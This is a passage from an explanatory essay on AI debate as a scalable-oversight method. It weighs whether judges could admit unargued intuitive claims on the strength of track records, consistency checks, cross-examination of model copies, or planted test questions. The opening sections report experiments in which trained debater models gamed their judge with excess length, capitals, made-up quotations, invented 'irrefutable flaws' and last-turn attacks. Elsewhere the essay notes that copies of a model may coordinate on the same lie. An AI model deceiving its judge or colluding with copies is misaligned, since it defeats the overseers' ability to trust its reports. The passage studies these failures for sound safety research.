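Adding Bob largely stopped this. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then held up instead of falling. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

Bob, however, learned to sway the judge by being long-winded. With no length limit, he soon won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that even with the limit Bob used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained an "irrefutable flaw". They don't count his lies as a failure of the protocol, because its purpose is to train Alice, and only her first answer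 is kept for later use. But this also means that the judge has no reason to believe Bob when he gives no argument.

The problem was worse with a judge that couldn't reason at length before deciding. Bob easily swayed this judge by making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply nearly restored her accuracy to its level with the stronger judge, although she too resorted to writing in capitals and making accusations.

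Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment from July 2026, in which training made the solutions more accurate but the judge's verdicts worse, because the critic increasingly won with spurious criticisms. In the longer version of that debate, the critic learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct and then condemn it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

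Another of Kenton and colleagues' tests resembles the situation of an honest debater with an unargued claim. They trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right, and did it well, when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. In either case, a debater's ability to recognise the right answer didn't readily turn into an ability to persuade.

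Judges may also defer to a debater who isn't trying to mislead them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, let the critic freely agree or disagree with a solution, and did no training. In one pair of models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from the critic making its mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check the solution for itself. Deferring helped overall when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and debate helped in five of eight comparisons. A judge that defers can therefore benefit from a trustworthy critic's intuition, but it has no protection against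 a critic that is trying to win.

It isn't clear how much the critic's training matters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and picking the ones the judge liked best. On ten programming questions, this made solutions more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect, but selecting the most persuasive criticisms as well made no clear difference.

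All of these experiments used problems with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two thirds of the problems without help, but it still accepted invented flaws as real when it had to decide quickly. A judge assessing an unargued claim would have no calculation to check, so it would probably be easier to mislead.

### Giving up true answers to keep out false ones

Keeping unargued claims out of debate gives up completeness to keep soundness. Barnes's safe judge ignores every argument that might be obfuscated, and would also ignore an unargued claim if the other side disputed it. If the remaining arguments didn't settle the question, the judge would return no verdict.

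Excluding unargued claims leaves only arguments that are short or can survive a few errors, so the judge will often miss the truth. If a hundred questions depend only on an intuition that is right 90% of the time, excluding honest reports of that intuition would lose the judge about 90 correct answers and avoid about 10 mistakes. But the judge can't get honest reports. If both debaters always claim to see that they are right, a judge who accepts such claims will get about 50 answers right and 50 wrong, with no way of knowing which are which.

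Returning no verdict is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If the question is whether a plan is safe, and the debater in favour has only a feeling that it is, people can refuse to go ahead. But if the debater against the plan has only a feeling that something will go wrong, a judge who ignores that warning and hears a respectable argument for the plan will approve it. Excluding unargued claims can therefore lead the judge to accept a false answer, unless the side proposing the action has to meet a very high standard of proof. For some decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient now or wait, neither option is the cautious one.

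### The knowledge that exclusion leaves unsupervised

Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would give people access to all of a model's knowledge. If a model recommends a plan because of its predicted consequences, they want people to be able to learn those consequences and reject the plan if they don't like them. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments that are short or robust enough to check. For those decisions, they write, people would have to find either a special class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot flaws or a way to trust the heuristics that models learn from data.

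Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also raise this difficulty in their plan for a debate-based safety case. They imagine a system that does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would take a person five to fifteen days. They say training it through debate might take too long, partly because knowledge acquired through heuristics is hard to translate into deductive arguments. A good researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running is knowledge of this kind.

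Keeping such judgments out of the debate doesn't stop the system from making them. If the experiments it chooses usually turn out well, the company will want to use the system whether or not it can defend each choice. The judge would then supervise only the decisions that come with good arguments, and not the ones that rest on intuition, which may be the most valuable.

A defender of exclusion can reply that the company shouldn't use a system for decisions the system can't defend. That would be consistent, but it would rule out nearly everything AlphaFold does. Biologists rely on its structures anyway, because they can compare its earlier predictions with experimental results.

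## The case for admitting claims on a track record

A judge could trust a debater because of her track record, as biologists trust AlphaFold. Alice can't show why her answer is right, but she can tell the judge that 94% of her past claims of this kind were right, and hand over a list of them. The judge can check the list, because comparing old answers with known outcomes takes little expertise. The judge would then treat her claim as 94% likely to be true, and Bob would have to find fault with the record or argue that it doesn't cover this claim.

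### A novice and two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a harder version of the question, in which two experts disagree and a novice has to choose between them without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives for one view and against the other
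- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records.

Debate relies on arguments, which Goldman thinks are hard for a novice to use because only experts can assess most of an expert's premises. The novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and this is some sign that the first has greater expertise. But a quick and polished answer may only show that the speaker was coached well.

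Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it looks. A colleague's agreement is evidence that an expert is right only if the colleague is more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. A colleague who agrees 80% of the time in both cases adds nothing. A judge who asked ten copies of one language model for a second opinion might learn very little, since the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Credentials have the same weakness, because they ultimately rest on agreement with whoever awarded them.

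Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But comparing interests doesn't help the judge of a debate, because both debaters have the same interest in winning.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If someone keeps getting such questions right in advance, the novice can infer that they have some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation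 when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands.

Goldman admits that novices can seldom see an expert's track record. A juror can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right. This is less of a problem with an AI system, which can answer thousands of test questions before the debate starts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is much more sceptical about Goldman's project, but agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue by assessing it themselves.

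American courts do some of this checking for jurors. Goldman explains that the governing test from 1923 was whether a scientific method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a wider set of criteria, including the method's known or potential rate of error. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience. There, an engineer had examined a failed tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his opinion, and wrote that a judge may ask how often an expert's experience-based method has produced wrong results. But an error rate is only one factor, and courts also admit experts who cannot give one. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the ordinary standards for expert testimony to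 machine output that a party presents without an expert, except for the output of simple instruments. The federal judiciary opened the proposal for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

### When experience produces skill

A track record shows how often someone was right, but not why they should go on being right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for expecting that. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what happens, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition and Klein had studied its successes, for example among fire commanders.

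Kahneman and Klein would trust an experienced fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse, because a burning building usually gives some sign beforehand and the commander has seen many fires. They would not trust a stock trader's feeling about a share. The trader may have just as much experience, but if public information reliably predicted the share's price, the price would already reflect it.

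The feedback also has to be independent of the judgment. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined those patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and many of them did develop it. His record would have looked excellent, even though his examinations were spreading the disease.

An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he could predict how each one would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell whether an intuition is correct from how it feels.

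These conditions are about people, and a machine may not need such a regular environment. Statistical formulas can pick up weak cues that people miss, and they apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas predicted better than professionals in 63 and worse in only 8. A judge therefore shouldn't dismiss an AI system's record just because human experts do badly in the same field. But machines do seem to need feedback, as people do. A model trained on a thousand predictions about the long-term effects of economic policies, but on few of the actual effects, has mostly learned to imitate those predictions.

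Kahneman and Klein also warn that skill at one task often doesn't extend to a neighbouring one. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Both the experts and the people watching them find it hard to see where the skill stops.

### Turning a record into a probability

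Alice's 94% means something only if the judge knows how she got it. A sound procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Before the debate, the judge defines a class of questions by features that anyone can see without knowing the answers. An example is "whether a named government will fall within six months".
2. Alice gives a probability for each question in a random sample from the class. Someone else stores her answers where she can't change them, and scores them when the outcomes are known.
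3. The judge sees both her calibration and her discrimination, next to the score of some simple rule, such as always giving the average frequency.
4. Alice answers the disputed question under the same conditions, and the judge gives her claim the frequency with which her similar claims came true.

Sealing the debater's answers prevents bluffing. If she has to record her answer before she knows which side she will argue, she can't adjust it to suit that side, so her report is as reliable as her intuition.

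The judge uses the measured frequency, not the probability Alice states. If the claims she called 99% certain came true 94% of the time, the judge treats her next such claim as 94% likely. So she gains nothing by consistently exaggerating.

The comparison with a simple rule is necessary because accuracy alone can mislead. If governments survive the six months in 94% of cases, a debater who always says "it will survive" is right 94% of the time with no discrimination and no knowledge of politics. An ignorant debater may also pass a test in subtler ways, so a good score doesn't prove knowledge.

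Even a sound track record supports only a few steps of an argument, because small chances of error add up. If ten claims are each 94% likely to be true and their errors are independent, there is only a 54% chance that all ten are true.

### How many past cases the judge needs

Suppose Alice has answered *n* independent questions from the class. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far her measured accuracy is likely to be from her true accuracy. The probability that the two differ by *ε* or more is at most

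2*e*^(−2*nε*²).

To be 95% sure that the measured figure is within 5 percentage points, the judge sets *ε* to 0.05 and requires this expression to be no more than 0.05. That gives *n* ≥ ln(40)/0.005, or at least 738 cases. Because *ε* is squared, getting within 1 point takes 25 times as many cases, about 18,400.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds whatever Alice's true accuracy is. If her accuracy is close to 94%, about 90 cases should be enough for a margin of 5 points under a common approximation. A judge might accept that for an ordinary question, though not for one where a mistake would be very harmful.

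For very reliable claims, the judge has to count errors instead. If Alice is wrong once in a thousand times, the chance that she gets *n* questions in a row right is 0.999^*n*, which falls below 5% at 2,995 questions. So the judge needs about 3,000 cases without an error to support an error rate below 0.1%, or about 4,700 if there is one error. Alice needed 99.9% confidence in each of her 100 subclaims to be 90% sure of her whole argument, and if the subclaims are of several kinds, she needs a record this long for each kind.

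All these figures assume independent cases. If Alice answers 3,000 questions about one election, a single misjudgment of the voters could make hundreds of her answers wrong together, so the judge learns much less than from 3,000 independent answers. Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but a language model may have read about what happened. Using new events avoids that problem, but the judge has to wait for the outcomes.

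### Which past cases count

Alice's 94% also depends on which of her past answers the judge counts. Suppose she has made 1,000 predictions about politics, and the disputed claim is about what a newly elected government will do three years from now. Her record might break down as follows. The last column gives the margin from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence.

| Past cases | Number | Right | Accuracy | Margin |
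|---|---|---|---|---|
| All political predictions | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | ±4 points |
| Predictions more than a year ahead | 100 | 67 | 67% | ±14 points |
| More than a year ahead, about a new government | 20 | 9 | 45% | ±30 points |

All three figures are correct. Alice will want the judge to use the top row, and Bob will want the bottom one. The cases in the bottom row are most like the disputed claim, but 20 cases are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from someone guessing at random. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among the rows the reference-class problem, where a reference class is the set of past cases used to infer a new claim's reliability. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that is probably the middle row, although someone has to decide how reliable the statistics must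 be.

A statistician might take a weighted average of the narrow and broad figures, but the right weights depend on how much new governments resemble old ones, which is what Alice and Bob disagree about.

Choosing the class before the debate stops either side from searching for a favorable one afterwards, but it requires more data. If the judge prepares 20 classes and wants to be 95% sure that all 20 measured accuracies are within 5 points of the true ones, the judge needs 1,337 cases per class by Hoeffding's inequality, or nearly 27,000 in total. Disputes will also remain, because no list of classes anticipates every question. An opponent who can choose the question may find an unusual one that formally belongs to a class with a good record.

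This is still some progress. Alice and Bob started with an intuition that neither could say anything useful about. They now disagree about whether a new government is a special case, and each can give reasons the judge understands.

### Confidence scores for protein structures

Protein-structure prediction already has something close to this procedure. Every two years, the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or soon will, but haven't published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. In the 2024 contest, the assessors reported that predictors hadn't missed the overall fold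 of any protein domain (a compact unit of a protein). Predictions of RNA structures in the same contest were much less reliable, so a record on proteins shouldn't be used to judge a claim about RNA.

An average over many proteins says little about one of them, which is why AlphaFold's own confidence scores are useful. The score for each amino acid predicts how closely the distances to nearby atoms will match the experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues tested this on 10,795 protein chains with structures newer than any in the training data. The best straight line through the results was

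measured score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17.

A chain with an average prediction of 90 would therefore measure about 88.6, and one with a prediction of 70 about 68.6, which is very good calibration. The predictions also help separate better chains from worse ones, with a correlation of 0.76. But they account for only about 58% of the variation between chains, so some chains do a good deal better or worse than predicted.

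These scores apply only to local structure. A prediction can have high scores throughout a two-domain protein and still place the domains at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate for such errors. A debater could cite a score of 95 to support a claim about the angle. The number would be real and come from a well-tested system, so a judge who didn't know what it measured could easily accept it.

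### Forecasts on Metaculus

People and AI systems also build comparable records on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where they answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring result runs from the bots trailing by 4.87 points to leading by 2.37.

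Other comparisons point the same way. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed a bot in first place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, on 20 August, and the news agency AFP later reported that AI systems had taken the top two places. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a similar result on another set of questions, in a comparison with people who have exceptionally good forecasting records.

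These results should not count in favor of any particular AI system. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A debater can cite the record of the team of the ten best bots only if it is that team. A bot picked because it came top probably had some good luck too, so it will likely do a little worse next season.

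Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The objection is a good one, though Goldman's novice would have reason to be wary of it because Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in the spring tournament all resolved between January and May. Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political forecasting practically impossible, partly because experts in a fifteen-year study had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. AI systems might do better, but nobody can have a scored record of their ten-year forecasts until ten years have passed.

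### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also provides a record of how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running. It gives models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment, and this continues for up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The model's final score depends on results on test data it never sees, not on how well it argues for its experiments.

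Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, to work under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight problems and a model's efficiency often differs enormously from one to another. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's figure.

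The problems are also tidier than real research, which provides no reliable score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few for statistical significance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, a judge who applied the 2.3 figure to a messier field would probably overestimate the model.

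They also tested something closer to an unargued claim by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608, where 1 is the typical change between one experiment and the next. Random variation in the experiments alone would produce an error of at least 0.211. The trend across models is now about halfway from the first figure to the second. So the models can partly predict how experiments will turn out, but a judge who admitted such predictions would have to allow for large errors.

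A similarly named benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), is much less useful for this purpose. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. But nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so this kind of record can show whether a model shares the experts' intuitions but not whether it has better ones. A model that noticed a strength all the researchers had missed would lose points for it.

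Jaffe and Sherburn's transcripts also contain an example of skill that doesn't extend to a related task. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and Jaffe and Sherburn judge that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant. A debater with a good record on these problems could cite it to support the claim that an experiment is worth running, but not the claim that the resulting improvement is real.

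## The case for testing an intuition through related questions

A track record requires past questions whose answers are now known, and some kinds of claim have none. The judge can still ask related questions. If Alice has a feel for whether a government will last three years, she should also have sensible answers about whether it will last one year and whether the opposition will replace it. Her answers have to be consistent with each other, and the judge can check that without knowing the true answers.

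### Two probabilities that can't both be right

Suppose Alice says there is a 0.7 chance that a government will fall by spring and, in reply to a separate question, a 0.5 chance that it won't. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the right probabilities add up to 1, but hers add up to 1.2. Her two errors must therefore total at least 0.2, so we can tell before spring that at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more.

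She would also lose money. At her own prices, she would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the government falls and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, so she would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds a test for AI systems on a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. By this theorem, a set of probabilities exposes its owner to a guaranteed loss if and only if it breaks the rules of probability. A search for bets that guarantee a loss therefore finds any such contradiction in the answers Alice has given.

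The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the 0.7 may be exactly right. Answers can also be consistent and still be bad. Suppose the government falls, and another forecaster had given 0.05 and 0.95. Those two numbers are consistent, but their average Brier score is 0.90, while Alice's is 0.17 (lower is better). De Finetti's theorem guarantees only that some coherent set of beliefs matches the consistent answers, and as Andrews points out, those beliefs could be terrible.

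### Failure rates in forecasting and law

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. The method is to find groups of questions whose true answers must satisfy a relation that a person can verify, put the questions to a model, and check whether its answers satisfy that relation. The paper tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

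| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Sports records and running totals move in only one direction over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

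The rows are not directly comparable because the scale for Bayes' rule uses a square root. A gap of 4 percentage points between the two sides counts as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, whereas negation needs a gap of 20. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. Fluri and colleagues also found rare but large failures when they mirrored chess positions.

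Fixing one kind of failure didn't fix the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both, its negation failures fell to 2.9%, but its paraphrasing failures rose to 17.3%.

The next tests were in law, where people often can't agree on the right decision or never learn whether it was right. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime. One model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its verdict only when its estimated probability of a violation was already close to 50%. But rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts. A tester who knows which facts the model relies on therefore finds far more failures than one who picks at random,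 and in a debate Bob would have a strong incentive to look for those facts.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and for versions of the same suspects with clearly better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but granted it when the criminal record was made worse. The low failure rate doesn't mean that the other decisions were good, since a model that denied bail to everyone would never fail this test.

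### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and compared the results with what later happened. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. If a model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the profit is

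−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. A result of 0.01 or more, roughly what 0.5 and 0.6 produce, counted as a failure. Alice's 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.043. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better, but the relationship depended heavily on which consistency check was used. The most informative check was whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. Across models, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score, where lower is better, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, which tests whether the chances of A and not-A add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so models that violated this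 rule more tended to forecast slightly better on the news questions. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions.

These results give some support to using consistency where no outcomes are available. For this purpose, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. But the correlation comes from models that were not trained to pass the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its results improved on the targeted checks, but its accuracy and its results on other checks did not reliably improve. A forecaster can also pass three of the ten checks by answering 50% to every question.

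More recent forecasters still contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave the model GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it related questions separately. Its squared error on pairs of opposite questions averaged 0.047, which corresponds to missing a total of 100% by about 22 points. They compared several ways to repair this:

- A language model without special training removed every contradiction they measured, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.
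- Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set also removed every contradiction, and improved the score by 2.8%.
- A model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions left some contradictions in place, but improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

So most of the benefit came from examining the reasons behind the conflicting answers. Unargued claims would benefit less, because they come with few reasons to examine. The results also show that a judge can't disqualify every debater who contradicts herself. Forecasting systems of this kind now rival human experts despite their contradictions, so such a rule would discard a lot of real knowledge. The judge would have to consider how large a contradiction is and how closely it bears on the disputed claim.

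### Asking a copy that doesn't know what is in dispute

Contradictions are much easier to avoid when all the questions are seen together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most language models did very well on two simple consistency measures, which compare the probabilities a model gives to the different outcomes of one event. By contrast, *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four AI specialists who each estimated the chance that the largest American AI stock-market launch of 2026 would come from one particular sector. None of them knew that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their estimates added up to 250%.

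In a debate, Alice can see everything said so far and adjust her story to match. The cross-examination rule that Barnes and colleagues designed makes this harder, because Bob questions a copy of Alice saved when she made the statement. That copy has no information about which branch of the debate is now in dispute.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, then 5 and 7 make two, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, her second figure is wrong, because only 7 is left. Without cross-examination, she can wait to see which part Bob attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which part Bob will attack. Bob then knows which part to attack, and if Alice later switches meanings, he can show the judge the contradiction.

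In theory the rule makes debate much more powerful. Suppose a computation's intermediate states are too large for the judge to read, and Alice can describe them only vaguely. Bob can ask copies of Alice about single bits of those states. If their answers are stable, together they give a complete account in which he can find the false step; if not, he can show the judge the inconsistency. However, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that cross-examination does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, since a copy that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reveal it. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no stable solution, because each debater would want to be unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with their own copies, and the opponent is a copy too.

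When a debater gives no details to question, Bob can combine cross-examination with consistency checks. He could ask one copy of Alice for the chance that the government falls within a year, and another for the chance that it falls within three years. If the first says 40% and the second says 30%, at least one is wrong. The copies should probably be made before Alice learns which side she will argue. Andrews recommends testing a model for consistency within a single role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

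Barnes and colleagues let Bob ask the same question around ten times and choose which answer to show. This is a reasonable way to expose a debater who keeps changing a definition, but it is unfair to an honest debater whose intuition varies a little. If Alice's copies give a stray answer 5% of the time, Bob has a 40% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts, so the judge should see all ten answers.

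Even then, agreement among the copies may mean little, because they tend to share mistakes and can often work out the same lie without communicating. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a language model repeats every time it answers a question, so asking the same model again would not reveal them. It finds that these errors stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger.

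### Planting questions with known answers

Bob could learn more if he knew some of the right answers himself. The planted questions that Brown-Cohen and Irving describe in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* would give him that advantage.

In the RSA-2048 example, where Alice says that none of a million stretches contains a prime factor, Bob can challenge her claim to know this. He multiplies two large primes and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether a certain stretch contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes, but the copy would have to factor the number to find out.

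If the copy fails, Bob can make his planted question the subject of the debate and win by revealing the factor. If the copy answers correctly, he has to dispute one of Alice's original statements instead. He should ask about some stretches that contain a factor and some that don't, so that the copy can't pass by always giving the same answer. With equal numbers of each, a copy that guesses at random has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten questions right.

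This works only if Bob can create a question whose answer he knows, and if the copy can't tell his question from the real ones. If he chose his primes slightly differently from the people who made RSA-2048, the copy might recognise his question as a test and truthfully say that it doesn't know the answer. Alice could then keep bluffing about RSA-2048.

For some problems, Bob can't produce such a question at all. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that nobody can predict without running the function. Suppose the puzzle is to find, for a random string *x*, a string *w* such that hashing the two together gives all zeros. Anyone can quickly check a proposed *w*. But to plant such a puzzle, Bob would first have to find a pair that hashes to all zeros, which is itself intractable, taking roughly 10^38 attempts for a 128-bit output.

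A small change to the puzzle makes it easy to plant a solution. Suppose the question gives both *x* and a target *y*, and asks for a *w* such that hashing *x* and *w* gives *y*. Bob can pick *x* and *w* at random, compute *y*, and present *x* and *y*, which look as random as in any other puzzle of this kind. The original puzzle seems almost the same, but it doesn't let him choose the target to fit a solution he already has.

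Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a general condition that would separate the two cases. One idea was to require that the opposite of each question come up nearly as often as the question itself. Bob could then take a random question and a random candidate solution, and ask whichever version of the question the candidate solves. But the opposite of an easy question can be intractable. For example, it is easy to tell whether two towns have a route between them of at most a given length, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether they have a longer route that never visits a town twice.

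A commenter on their post asked why the copy couldn't just answer "I don't know" to a planted question. That answer counts against Alice only if there is reason to think the planted question is about as hard as the real one. The researchers replied that they didn't know how to formalise this kind of similarity "in a plausibly useful way". Prover-estimator debate, a protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed later, doesn't rely on planted questions.

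Planting works only for problems where it is easy to construct a question from a known answer but hard to work out the answer from the question. Some practical problems may be like this. For example, a programmer can insert a bug into working code and see whether Alice finds it, although inserted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones. But Bob can't create a realistic scan of a diseased patient unless he knows how the disease affects a scan, and he can't create a government that will fall in three years. For questions like these, he would have to use past cases whose outcomes he has looked up, and he and Alice would again be arguing about which past cases count.

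## The case for giving the judge the learned heuristic itself

Track records and consistency checks test a debater's answers, but the heuristic that produced the answers stays inside the network. Some researchers would rather extract the heuristic in a form people can read, so the judge can use it directly.

Alice can hardly defend a heuristic during a debate. Suppose she tells the judge that, in physics problems, arguments from energy are right more often than arguments from forces. In ordinary debate, as Barnes described it in the AXRP interview, Alice would say how well the rule had worked on each half of her training data, Bob would dispute one of the two figures, and they would keep halving the disputed data, as in the prime count. But neither debater has those figures, because an efficient learner keeps the rule and discards the details of the cases it learned from.

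The alternative is to go through the data once, before any debate, and produce guidance that judges can consult whenever a claim depends on experience. Christiano proposed this and calls it learning the prior, while Barnes calls it imitative generalisation. In the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes wrote that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, and that imitative generalisation "is trying to fill this gap".

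### Searching for guidance that people can use

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, begins with a case that needs no machine learning. A person can study a small set of past forecasting questions with known outcomes and use the lessons to answer some new questions. If there are too many new questions, people can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to imitate them and answer the rest. The network then only has to handle more questions of the same kind. People have done the riskier part of applying lessons from the old questions to the new ones.

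Nobody can study billions of past cases, though. Christiano therefore proposes a search for a text, *z*, containing what a person would have learned from them. For forecasting, *z* might include some methods of extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions, and estimates such as "each person with this disease infects two to three others". The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible a candidate *z* is on its face.
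2. They assume that *z* is true and use it to predict the answers to past cases, one at a time.
3. A computer searches for the *z* with the best combined score on plausibility and prediction.
4. People use that *z* to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate their answers.

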